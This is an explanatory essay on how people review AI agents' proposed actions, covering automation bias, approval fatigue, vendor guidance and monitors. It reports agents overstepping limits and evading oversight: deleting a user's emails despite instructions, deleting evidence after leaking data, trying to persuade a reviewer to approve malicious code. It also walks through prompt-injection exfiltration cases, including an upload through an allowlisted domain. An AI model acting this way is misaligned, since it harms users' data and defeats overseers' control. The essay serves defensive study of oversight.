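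Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) lists several explanations the researchers considered: people like to save effort, tend to do less when they share a task, and may treat a computer as an authority. Skitka also asks whether people fail to look at the other instruments, or look and then give them less weight than the computer. The answer matters for approval prompts because showing a file's contents would help a reviewer who lacks evidence, but not one who has it and defers to the agent anyway.

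Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a cockpit display showed a false message about an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire, but almost all of them shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

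The 65 percent figure can't serve as an estimate for agents. The students had only seconds to respond while also doing another task, whereas a reviewer can usually take as long as they like. But the students could see a gauge they knew was accurate. The reviewer in the invoice example sees only a file name and a recipient, and has nothing independent to check them against.

### From "is this safe?" to "is this done?"

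Li and colleagues argue that delegating a task changes what people ask. An unexpected email from a stranger gives the recipient a reason to wonder whether it is safe, but people who have told an agent to answer their email have already decided to rely on the agent and mostly want to know whether the work is finished.

The person who reviews an agent's actions is usually also its user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users are trying to reach their own goals while also judging whether each step is accurate, safe and likely to have bad consequences. Unlike a security guard, who loses nothing by turning a visitor away, a user who refuses an agent's request delays their own work.

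The invoice leak is especially easy to approve when the reviewer is focused on finishing the task. The file exists, the auditor is waiting for it, and sending it completes the task. If the reviewer only asks whether the job is done, every visible detail supports approval. A separate request to send data to a stranger would at least interrupt the task, but here sending the file is both the leak and the task's last step.

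The argument is plausible, but Li and colleagues didn't test it directly. All their participants had a task to complete, and a short tutorial encouraged them to concentrate on it. A direct test would need a comparison group whose only job was to look for attacks.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, come closer to measuring what supervision adds. They studied agents that operate websites with deceptive designs, such as pre-ticked consent boxes. In one case, an agent subscribing to a content creator wrongly assumed that it had to consent to personalized advertising, and did so without asking the user. People who could watch an agent and take over at any time avoided more of the deceptive designs than the agent did alone. But supervising narrowed their attention and added to their mental load, and some of the designs still worked.

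All of this can happen without the agent arguing for its proposal. However, TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* reports that in testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent tried and failed to persuade a person to approve malicious code.

### The HAT-Lab experiment

Li and colleagues built HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace, for their study of 303 people. It includes working copies of ordinary tools, such as an email program, and nine tasks in which an attack or a fault makes the agent act against the user's interests. The tasks included choosing job candidates, preparing a medical report, booking travel and answering email. In the researchers' own tests, the intended manipulation succeeded 98.9 percent of the time, so when participants missed an attack, it was rarely because the attack had failed.

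People noticed something wrong in 8.6 percent of cases with the disclaimer, 20.0 percent with the constant reminder and 25.0 percent with the interrupting alert (see the comparison of agent studies above).

Participants correctly described the attack less often, in 2.7 percent of cases with the disclaimer and 17.2 percent with the alert. A reviewer at an approval gate might refuse an action on a vague suspicion, but will find it hard to justify delaying the work without being able to say what is wrong.

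The alert helped much more in some tasks than in others:

| Task | What the agent did | Noticed with the disclaimer | Noticed with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Web research** | Gave invented citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| **Cover letters** | Used an odd spelling | 6.3% | 40% |
| **Email** | Sent private information to an attacker | 9.3% | 15% |
| **Travel booking** | Inflated a competitor's price | 7.9% | 15% |

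The researchers attribute the email result to the effort of checking, and that explanation fits the other tasks too. A person can spot an odd spelling by rereading a letter, but has to compare several messages to work out that a reply contains information its recipient shouldn't have. A person who gets an alert reading only "check this" still has to do all of that work.

The leak in the email task was also harder to catch than it would have been with an approval prompt, which would have shown the reply before it was sent. After sending the private information, the agent deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply, so there was little left to find. The 15 percent figure therefore measures how often people notice a leak after the evidence is gone, and is a weaker guide to how often they would refuse to send the reply.

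### Problems with the HAT-Lab figures

The 8.6 percent detection rate in the paper's abstract comes only from the group that received the weakest warning, a disclaimer. Only 24 percent of that group noticed the disclaimer, so it was close to no warning at all. The rate across all three groups was 14.1 percent. The abstract describes the 8.6 percent as a share of participants, but both rates are probably shares of tasks, because the paper also counts 85 of the 303 participants (28 percent) as having noticed an attack.

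The reported group sizes are inconsistent. The method description gives 101, 103 and 99 people, while the results give 183, 60 and 60. The overall rate of 14.1 percent fits the sizes in the results, since nearly equal groups would have produced a rate of about 18 percent.

This affects the email result most. Each person did three of the nine tasks, so a group of 60 has roughly 20 people per task. Fifteen percent of 20 is three people, and the 95 percent interval for that result runs from about 3 to 38 percent. The alert may have had no effect in the email task, or it may have helped as much as in some of the other tasks.

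Only two of the nine tasks involved private data going to the wrong place. One was the email task. In the other, a secretarial agent arranged a medical appointment and then booked a flight, mentioning the user's recent heart surgery in the booking's "special requests" field. The remaining seven, which involved such things as biased rankings, a false medical score and a malicious software package, are evidence about trust in agents generally, but not about exfiltration.

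Participants didn't have to refuse any actions. The researchers asked them afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted "Unsure" as noticing. Every task contained an attack, so the researchers couldn't measure how often people would have given the same answers about an agent that was working properly. Some of the increase in noticing from 8.6 to 25.0 percent could therefore be general suspicion, which would also lead reviewers at an approval gate to refuse more legitimate actions.

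Li and colleagues also report a gap between knowing about a risk and acting on it. Participants rated the attack on the medical report as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed only 7.3 percent of such attacks. In the paper's sample questionnaire, people read about the manipulation before rating how serious it is. If the medical task used the same format, participants rated the risk after learning about it, so the rating doesn't show what they had in mind while they worked.

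### Warnings that increased trust

Li and colleagues found that some warnings increased trust in the agent among participants who saw the reminders or alerts but missed the attack. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These participants seem to have taken the warnings as a sign that the system was carefully designed and was protecting them.

An approval prompt could have the same effect. An agent that asks before sending each email looks cautious, so a user may conclude that it would also have caught anything seriously wrong. But most prompts appear for every action of a given type, whether or not anything has checked the contents.

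Participants who missed the attack despite the alert also rated the experience as more pleasant than participants who noticed the attack (4.59 versus 3.96 out of 5). A company that judged its warnings by user satisfaction could easily keep one that reassures people without helping them spot attacks.

The study's other findings on trust are harder to interpret. People with low trust in the agent's output noticed 23.2 percent of attacks, compared with 7.0 percent for those with higher trust. But they rated their trust after seeing the output, so noticing a problem may have lowered it. The evidence on people's initial trust in AI is inconsistent. In one comparison, those who noticed an attack had started with slightly less trust (3.68 against 3.96 out of 5). In another, people with low and high initial trust noticed attacks almost equally often (8.2 and 8.3 percent).

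### People who checked the wrong thing

People sometimes check an agent's work even when they trust it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made a mistake that caused the supplied tests to fail in two others, and made a mistake that the tests didn't catch in the remaining two. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

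Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes for which the researchers had a result. Most of the others got past people who had made some effort to check:

| What participants did about the hidden mistake | Cases |
|---|---|
| **All cases** | 71 |
| **Did some checking beyond the required tests** | 65 |
| **Checked a risk related to the task's requirements** | 40 |
| **Produced evidence that revealed the mistake** | 35 |
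| **Recognised the mistake** | 30 |
| **Fixed it** | 26 |

They fixed another two without a check aimed at a particular risk. The largest loss came where participants checked something, but not something relevant. For example, one task was to add up a customer's charges and refunds, and the agent's code ignored refunds. A participant could rerun the supplied example, or ask the agent to check its own work, and learn nothing about refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have revealed the mistake, because the balance should have been zero.

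A careful reviewer could fail in the same way in the invoice example. They might open report.csv, compare several amounts with the original invoices and find them all correct. The raw rows are accurate, so this check would only make the file look safer. The reviewer has to ask whether the auditor should receive the rows at all.

These were programming mistakes in short exercises, and people fixed between 8 and 75 percent of them, depending on the task. Some participants said the stakes felt low. The overall rate of 39 percent therefore doesn't apply directly to leaks, though the way people went wrong is probably relevant.

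### Confidence is a poor guide

Participants in the programming study were about as confident when they missed a hidden mistake as when they fixed it. In the first half of the session, their average confidence was 4.12 out of 5 for misses and 4.30 for fixes. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 misses.

Two other measures, time on task and self-rated thoroughness, were more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the mistake and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also rated themselves as more thorough when they succeeded (4.14 versus 3.49). An employer checking whether someone reviewed a request properly would learn more by asking what they checked than by asking how sure they are.

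A better display can make confidence even less informative. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, 12 people judged four finished answers with an ordinary display of the agent's work and four with a redesigned one. Half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy rose slightly with the redesigned display, from 72.9 to 77.1 percent.

The published averages are detailed enough to reconstruct the number of judgments behind them:

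| | Ordinary display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers accepted** | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| **Correct answers rejected** | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| **Confidence when accepting a wrong answer** | 3.64 out of 7 | 4.82 out of 7 |
| **Confidence when accepting a correct answer** | 5.05 out of 7 | 4.71 out of 7 |

On this reconstruction, the redesigned display's entire gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people no longer rejected. They rejected no more wrong answers than with the ordinary display. People using the ordinary display were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, but that difference disappeared with the redesigned display.

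Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the design may have contributed, because it put a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent's record described as met, even if the record was wrong. One participant said the system seemed "100% confident" because of the marks. An approval prompt that listed "recipient verified" and "file ready" in green could create the same impression while leaving out the restriction that matters.

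The study had so few participants that the 95 percent interval for the rise in confidence about wrongly accepted answers runs from almost no effect to a very large one. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have made the measured difference between the two displays smaller than it would be in everyday use.

### Does expertise help?

Li and colleagues report an "Expert's Paradox", in which people with advanced technical skills noticed fewer attacks than others did. The gap appeared with all three warnings:

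| | Technical experts | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclaimer** | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| **Reminder** | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| **Alert** | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Experts may concentrate on the quality of what the agent produces and take the way it works for granted. In the task where the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the experts noticed anything, compared with 8.1 percent of the others.

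The evidence for a paradox is weak. If everyone with the disclaimer did three tasks and the results are independent, the 95 percent interval for that gap runs from the experts doing about 2 points better to 7 points worse. It is safer to conclude that technical skill gave people no clear advantage.

Skill did help in the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Beginners fixed 16.7 percent of the hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent, though the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

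These results are compatible because the two studies required different kinds of knowledge. A programmer needs skill to notice that a calculation ignores refunds, whereas a reviewer can spot many leaks just by knowing who should receive what. Expertise in shell commands helps a reviewer judge a complicated command but not an ordinary email. In the invoice example, the most useful thing to know is that the user said "summary totals only".

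Using agents may also weaken the skills that reviewers need. Mitchell and colleagues apply a 1983 argument, known as the irony of automation, that the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared they are to step in when it fails. An accountant who once reconciled invoices by hand would know roughly what an auditor normally receives, but a successor who has only ever approved an agent's work might not. The argument is reasonable, but some of the evidence for it comes from other kinds of work, such as writing essays, and doesn't show how quickly reviewers of outbound actions would lose their judgment.

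### Does training help?

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions from the automation, but no less likely to miss problems that it failed to report. They also found that pairs made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Requiring a second approver may therefore add less protection than a company expects.

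The reduction in commission errors is encouraging for approval gates, because approving a harmful proposal is a commission error. But participants in this research could compare the automation's instructions with other information. A reviewer trained to look for contrary evidence still can't find it in a prompt that leaves it out.

People may learn more from failing than from advice. In the programming study, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before they began the last three. They fixed 27.8 percent of the hidden mistakes in the first three tasks and 51.4 percent in the last three. The share who did extra checking hardly changed (91.7 and 91.4 percent), but more of them checked something relevant and understood what they found. One participant had begun to suspect "a trap in the questions".

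That suspicion makes it hard to generalize the improvement to everyday work. Participants had just learned that the exercise contained hidden mistakes, whereas a user whose agent has behaved well for months has no such reason to look for any. The participants had also had more practice by then, which could account for part of the gain.

The effect of an obvious failure also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the task came directly after one in which the tests had failed, but 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The 11 cases came from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

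Li and colleagues propose using HAT-Lab for security training, much as pilots use flight simulators. More than 90 percent of the people who noticed an attack with the reminder or the alert said they would be more careful in future, but the researchers didn't test whether they were. If attention does fall after a single correct task, the effect of the training would have to last through the hundreds or thousands of harmless requests that normally come before a leak.

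## Changing when and how people are asked

Training relies on reviewers staying alert through a long run of harmless requests. Developers can also send reviewers fewer requests, ask at a better point in the task, or let people decide some requests in advance. The companies that build agents recommend versions of all three, and researchers have begun to test them.

### What the vendors advise

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers whose agents operate a browser or desktop, set out detailed rules in its June 2026 version. They sort risky actions into three levels:

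| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| **The user takes over** | The final step of changing a password, or getting past a browser's security warning |
| **The agent asks just before acting** | Sending or posting to a third party, deleting data, changing who has access, confirming a payment |
| **Clear permission in the original request is enough** | Uploading files, logging in to a site the user named, sending sensitive data for a use the user specifically approved |

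The agent should do as much safe work as it can, then ask for approval immediately before the risky step. If that step would share sensitive data, the prompt should state what the data is, who will receive it and why. Typing sensitive data into a form counts as sending it, presumably because a website can record the text before anyone submits the form.

An approval prompt that followed these rules would give the reviewer more information than the one in the invoice example, which showed only a file name and a recipient. But while the rules would require approval to email report.csv, an agent uploading it to the auditor's website might treat the user's original request as permission. The user allowed only totals, so the upload should still need approval. However, OpenAI offers the rules as text to add to the agent's instructions, so what the request covers depends on the model's interpretation.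 A model that has mistaken a vendor's note for the user's wishes could easily get this wrong too.

Instructions like these are also weaker than an approval gate, because nothing blocks the action if the model ignores them. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent began deleting the researcher's emails anyway.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, recommends that ordinary software with fixed rules make the final decision about when to ask a person. Its *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that planted text could persuade a language model to rate a dangerous request as low-risk. Under the AWS baseline, agents can read without approval but need one reviewer's approval for low-risk changes. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which may involve several reviewers or a separate channel. If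 nobody answers in time, the program should normally block the action.

The advice on fatigue is less consistent. AWS warns that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals". A February 2026 version of OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* tells developers who connect outside tools to let users confirm every operation, including reads. Yet OpenAI's own staff now describe frequent prompts as a security problem. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that frustrated users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, give it full access, write overly broad rules or approve commands they don't understand. Inside OpenAI, a sizable minority of users let Codex run any command beginning with "python". Microsoft told the US standards agency NIST in March 2026 that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go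 to human reviewers.

OpenAI and AWS agree that an agent should ask before it sends something to an outsider, deletes data or spends money, and that reviewers need to see more than the name of the action. AWS wants them to see the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences, with the key points highlighted. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises users to check the details of each request and consider whether they are comfortable sharing the information. None of this advice specifically calls for showing the user's own restriction next to the request, as the ledger interface tested by Hossain and colleagues did.

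Their experiment is the best support for the advice on what to display. Santos-Grueiro found that models often act on approvals that no longer hold, which supports rechecking an action just before it runs. When OpenAI rewrote its computer-use guide in November 2026, it included such a check in a sample program, because a page may change after the user approves a click. Neither OpenAI nor AWS cites an experiment showing that its way of sorting actions helps reviewers catch more harmful ones.

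### Asking only about consequential actions

The simplest way to reduce prompts is to let an agent work freely within limits and ask before crossing them. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that, by default, Codex runs commands without network access, can change files only in the project folder and temporary folders, and asks before going further. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the limits. The other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode.

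This design is fairly well suited to catching exfiltration, because a command can't upload a file without the network. But routine downloads need the network too, so a reviewer would still see many harmless requests for each leak.

Some designs also consider whether an action can be undone. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show this and warn more strongly about actions that are hard to reverse. Google Cloud has proposed "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that a user can reverse them together. These ideas would help with deleted files but do little about leaks. A user can withdraw access to a shared document but can't take back copies that others have already made. To guard against leaks, a system has to treat any action that could send private data outside as irreversible, including some visits to web pages.

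*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that payments, deletions, passwords, permission changes and external messages each need an explicit rule, though they don't all need the same kind of oversight. A complete list is hard to make. Codex always asks before a connected app does something destructive if the tool is labelled destructive, but the user may get no prompt if the label is wrong.

Prompt injection makes such gaps more serious, because an attacker can look for a route that the rules exempt from approval. Suppose reviewers catch 45 percent of leaks when every action needs approval, and new rules would let a fifth of leaks skip review. Reviewers would then have to catch more than 56 percent of the leaks they still reviewed (0.45 ÷ 0.8) for the new rules to stop more leaks overall.

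Yan's experiment partly tests whether fewer prompts improve the catch rate. In it, 34 people decided on all 18 actions. For another 44, a language model sorted the actions beforehand, so they saw only ten prompts, including all seven for actions that went beyond the task.

The second group, which saw the shorter list, blocked 53.9 percent of unwanted actions, compared with 59.6 percent for people who saw everything. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the experiment gives no sign that selective asking helped, even though a shorter list should make unwanted actions easier to catch. Eighteen prompts are too few to cause much fatigue, so selective asking might still help someone who uses an agent all day.

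### Approving a plan

Wang and colleagues describe ACE, a research design in which the user decides on an abstract plan instead of each step. The coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and later has a separate checkpoint for the finished code. Users can comment on the plan as well as accept or refuse it.

People seem to engage with plans, since Claude Code users reject 39 percent of them. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that much of their oversight happened before the agent acted. The developers set limits in advance and worked on plans with the agent. They also watched it work and reviewed its output afterwards.

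*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether plans make a difference by comparing four oversight strategies with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person was involved.

Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but plans helped people less in stopping or correcting such actions once they became visible. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised that the moment called for judgment. No strategy was best on every subjective measure.

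In the formula for leaks stopped, a good plan may reduce the number of harmful actions an agent attempts, which is still a benefit even if the catch rate barely changes. However, Chen and colleagues measured problematic actions in general, and a plan that prevents misunderstandings won't necessarily prevent an attack. An agent that misreads a request may reveal its mistake in the plan, but planted instructions can take effect after the user has approved the plan.

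An approved plan can still limit the damage if the surrounding program enforces it. If the plan for the invoice task lists the auditor as the only recipient, and the agent follows planted instructions to send the rows to a stranger, the program can block the message or ask for approval again. This recipient check would not stop the leak in the example, because the plan allows emailing a file to the auditor. To stop that leak, the plan would also have to specify what the file may contain, and something would have to check the file. A second checkpoint like Devin's lets a person check it after the agent has read the untrusted content.

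### Choosing the moment

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat the timing of confirmations as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people use agents for tasks such as planning a trip and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. When the result was wrong, people typically reviewed the history from the beginning, found the mistake, corrected it and had the agent redo the work that followed. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

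Frequent checks take time, but rare checks mean redoing more work after a mistake. Zhou and colleagues built a model that places checks where they minimise the expected total time. A simplified version shows the trade-off. Take a task with *n* steps, each lasting *t* seconds and going wrong with probability *p*. The user spends *a* seconds on a check after every *k* steps. If anything has gone wrong, the agent repeats those *k* steps, and the user checks again. The expected time is:

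expected time = (n ÷ k) × (k × t + a) ÷ (1 − p)^k

The last term is the chance that all *k* steps go right. With 30 steps of 30 seconds each, a 2 percent chance of error per step and 30 seconds per check, the results are:

| When the user checks | Expected time |
|---|---|
| **After every step** | 30.6 minutes |
| **After every 5 steps** | 19.9 minutes |
| **After every 10 steps** | 20.2 minutes |
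| **Only at the end** | 28.4 minutes |

The numbers are invented, and this version leaves out the time needed to find and correct the mistake. But it shows why a few checks can be better than either extreme.

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people monitor agents and repair their mistakes, both with intermediate checks and with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks reduced completion time by 13.54 percent, and 39 of the 48 preferred them.

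The experiment concerned honest mistakes that the agent could correct by redoing some work. Exfiltration doesn't fit that model, because redoing an email doesn't retrieve the data. A schedule that weighted leaks very heavily would put a check before every outbound action, which would bring back the frequent prompts the model was meant to avoid. A schedule based only on time might put the check just after the agent had sent the file.

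Still, an earlier check could help in the invoice example. If the agent showed the user report.csv as soon as it had created the file, the user would be judging whether the file was right, not whether to finish the task. The agent would already have read the vendor's note by then, so the check could reveal the effect of the planted instructions. The program would need to check the file again before sending it, in case the agent had changed it. None of these studies has tested such a check against leaks.

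Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. A similar delay after reviewers approve an outbound message would let them take back a hasty click, which could help if some missed leaks are slips that people notice a moment later. It wouldn't help reviewers who still thought the message was fine.

### Letting users write rules in advance

Yan's main question was whether people would be better protected if they set their own rules before the agent started. The study analysed 113 people from outside the software industry. The remaining 35, who weren't in either of the groups described above, each wrote four rules, one for each of these kinds of action:

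- spending money
- sending or publishing information
- deleting something
- accessing private information

For each, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never", then supervised the same 18 actions as everyone else. The overreach (the seven actions beyond the task) came from the agent itself, not from an attacker.

The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action (95 percent interval, 8.1 to 32.1 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group whose actions a model had sorted, though that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

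Careless "allow" rules explain little of this. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for only 10. Most of the unwanted actions therefore came back to them as prompts:

| How the decision was made | Unwanted actions that ran | Unwanted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **By a rule, with no prompt** | 15 | 31 |
| **By the user, at a prompt** | 133 | 66 |
| **Total** | 148 | 97 |

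People approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that ran. Even if the "allow" rules had let nothing through, 54 percent of the overreach would still have happened. The figure was 40 percent among people who had no rules and decided on every action.

When prompted about overreach, people with rules approved 66.8 percent of requests, compared with 40.3 percent for people without rules. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it. They may have been the most cautious participants, which would make those who saw prompts look more permissive. But this can't explain the lower overall blocking rate, which counts every unwanted action, including those that a "never" rule stopped.

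The experiment doesn't show why people with rules approved more. Setting a rule may have felt like a precaution in itself, making the later prompt seem less important. If so, the rules would resemble the warnings in the HAT-Lab experiment that reassured people who had missed an attack. People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so those with rules didn't seem to notice that they had less protection.

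Choosing "ask" can also be sensible. Someone who wants to approve an airport taxi but refuse a lounge pass can't express that with one rule about spending. "Never" rules blocked 11 actions that the task required. The rule on private information covered only actions that went beyond the task, so "never" would not have blocked anything the task required. Still, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", 10 chose "never" and 2 chose "allow". They didn't know which actions were coming, so "ask" may have seemed reasonable.

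People also changed their minds at the prompt. Before the session, they had answered questions about some of the same actions. They approved 24 of the 56 prompts for overreach that matched an earlier answer of "never".

These results call for caution because nobody's real money or data was at stake and each session covered a single scripted day. Yan also recruited extra people for the group with rules after the original random assignment, although the gap was slightly larger in the original sample, at 25.0 points. The effect on workload is less clear. People with rules spent an average of 128.8 seconds on decisions, including the time spent setting rules, compared with 142.1 seconds for people without them, and the difference could be chance. The savings could grow over months of use, because people would set the rules only once.

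An attack would make "ask" rules even less useful, because the attacker can try to make each request look like part of the task. A "never" rule doesn't depend on how the request looks to the user, so the attacker can't use planted text to persuade the user to allow the action. But the program still has to recognise which actions the rule covers. Yan built a prototype that uses a language model to categorise tools by their descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, the prototype failed to stop 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11 percent. Yan did not test descriptions written to deceive the model.

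A broad "never" rule would be no use in the invoice task anyway, since the user wants the agent to email the auditor.

### Reusable approvals with limits

A narrower rule could cover both the data and the recipient. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConLeash, a system that offers such rules at the approval prompt. It works with tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services.

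If a user always allows an email tool so that the agent can send one financial report, the agent may later email any file to anyone. ConLeash instead offers choices about which files the agent may attach and who may receive them. It describes each tool call by four features:

φ = (where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is, what the action does)

A later call runs without a prompt only if all four features fall within what the user has already approved. For example, if a user lets the agent search one project folder, it can search there again without asking. Searching the user's whole home folder would trigger a new prompt, and the user could refuse the search or widen the permission.

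Users can also set limits that no later approval overrides, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients. ConLeash labels sensitive data and keeps the label attached as the data moves between tools. In one of the researchers' examples, the agent compresses a sensitive file and tries to email the archive, and the system blocks the email because the archive still carries the file's label.

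On 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, ConLeash let 98.3 percent of harmless calls run without a prompt and caught 99.4 percent of those that went beyond the user's permission. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls, or 95.5 percent. These figures measure how well the software recognises a limit, not how often a person then makes the right decision.

Sixteen people also tried ConLeash and a conventional design. They granted reusable permissions 3.5 times as often when the permissions had limits, and 15 preferred ConLeash. All 16 trusted it more than a system in which a language model consents for them. This is encouraging evidence that people will use narrower permissions, but the preferences of 16 people can't show that they would catch more leaks.

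The invoice example is still difficult. A user could reasonably let the agent email files from the invoice folder to the auditor. If the agent had saved report.csv there, that permission might cover it, and the agent could send it without another prompt. Tracking the data creates a different problem. A rule that blocked everything derived from the raw invoices would also block the totals, which the agent is allowed to send. The program would have to treat sums of the rows as safe to send, but not copies of them.

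AWS recommends that each reusable approval cover a specific command, type of input or resource, and that users be able to revoke it. High-risk actions should not qualify, or should need fresh approval at regular intervals. AWS also advises against allowing every future action of a given type. Yan suggests that a system could detect repeated approvals for the same recipient and propose a rule for that recipient alone. This would avoid many prompts, but it would also make it easier to leak data to a regular recipient such as the auditor.

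### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stop them. Providers must also enable the people overseeing these systems to stay aware of automation bias. The article doesn't require an approval prompt before every action.

Many office agents fall outside this requirement. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act has no separate category for agents, so the rules depend largely on what an agent does and whom it affects. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but one that processes invoices and reconciles accounts generally isn't, unless it also assesses people's creditworthiness. Data protection law still covers any personal data the invoice agent handles.

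Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The proposal was still pending in April 2026, so an amendment may since have replaced the original date.

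## Automated checks beside or in place of the reviewer

Software can block some leaks without relying on anyone's attention. It can limit where an agent sends data, track which files contain restricted data, or pass each proposed action to a second model for a decision. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer review by a second model as a replacement for most approval prompts.

### Limits on where data can go

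A sandbox is an environment where a program can reach only approved files and network addresses. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they hold even when planted instructions mislead the model. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of credentials, which the agent can't send to anyone if they never enter the sandbox.

Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and change those in the project folder, but it denies network access by default. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut approval prompts by 84 percent, because the agent could do most of its work within these limits without asking. A sandbox can therefore protect data and also reduce the demands on the reviewer's attention.

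Most tasks need some network access, so companies also keep lists of approved destinations. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The reviewer then gets prompts mainly about unfamiliar domains, where their decision is more likely to matter.

Such a list wouldn't stop report.csv from going to the auditor, and neither would a plan that names only the recipient. To prevent that leak, the limit would have to apply to the rows. If an ordinary program added up the invoices and gave the agent only the totals, the agent would have no rows to send. But someone would have to set this up before the task began, and the agent couldn't investigate a discrepancy between invoices it couldn't read.

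Approving a destination can also allow more than the approver realised. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that contains only the folder the user has selected. Cowork's list of approved addresses included Anthropic's own service, which it depends on. An outside report showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The network check allowed the upload because the address was on the list.

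Anthropic concluded that approving a domain means approving everything anyone can do through it. Cowork now accepts requests to the service only if they carry the session's own credentials, so an upload to someone else's account fails.

Anthropic also argues that the limits should suit the user. Because Cowork is for office workers, it relies more on fixed boundaries than Claude Code does.

### Tracking where data came from

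The ledger interface described earlier needs a program that works out what an outbound action would really transfer. Hossain and colleagues built one and tested it separately from their study of reviewers. It records the tool calls the agent makes and their effects, and ignores the agent's own account of them. When the agent creates a file, the monitor marks it as descended from everything that went into it:

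ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(input 1) ∪ ancestry(input 2) ∪ …

This rule is deliberately cautious. If the agent reads a confidential file while writing a new one, the new file counts as derived from it, even if nothing was copied. Before an outbound action, the monitor compares the planned transfer with the user's policy and returns "allowed", "violation", or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

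This monitor was designed for cases like the invoice leak. It would block the email because its record would show that report.csv came from raw invoice rows, and the policy allows only totals.

The monitor can still let the totals through, because it checks how the agent derived the file, and a policy can list the permitted transformations, such as adding up a column. But a person or a program has to turn "summary totals only" into such a policy. Hossain and colleagues take the policy as given, so they don't address this hard part of the problem.

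In a test on 120 scripted actions that would break the policy, the monitor flagged 107 (89.2 percent), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It flagged 95 percent of the violations that were visible in the request and 86.2 percent of the cumulative ones. On 120 matching harmless actions, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice.

In another test, two small language models carried out tasks containing attacks. One setting approved every action, and the other blocked violations and unknowns:

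| | Every action approved | Monitor blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B: attacks that took effect** | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 6 of 120 (5.0%) |
| **Llama 3.1 8B: harmless tasks completed** | 104 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| **Qwen3 8B: attacks that took effect** | 58 of 120 (48.3%) | 7 of 120 (5.8%) |
| **Qwen3 8B: harmless tasks completed** | 110 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

Compared with no protection, the monitor greatly reduced harm in the test while interfering little with legitimate work. Each check took only about 24 milliseconds and needed no further calls to a language model. The test doesn't measure how much the monitor would add to a human reviewer.

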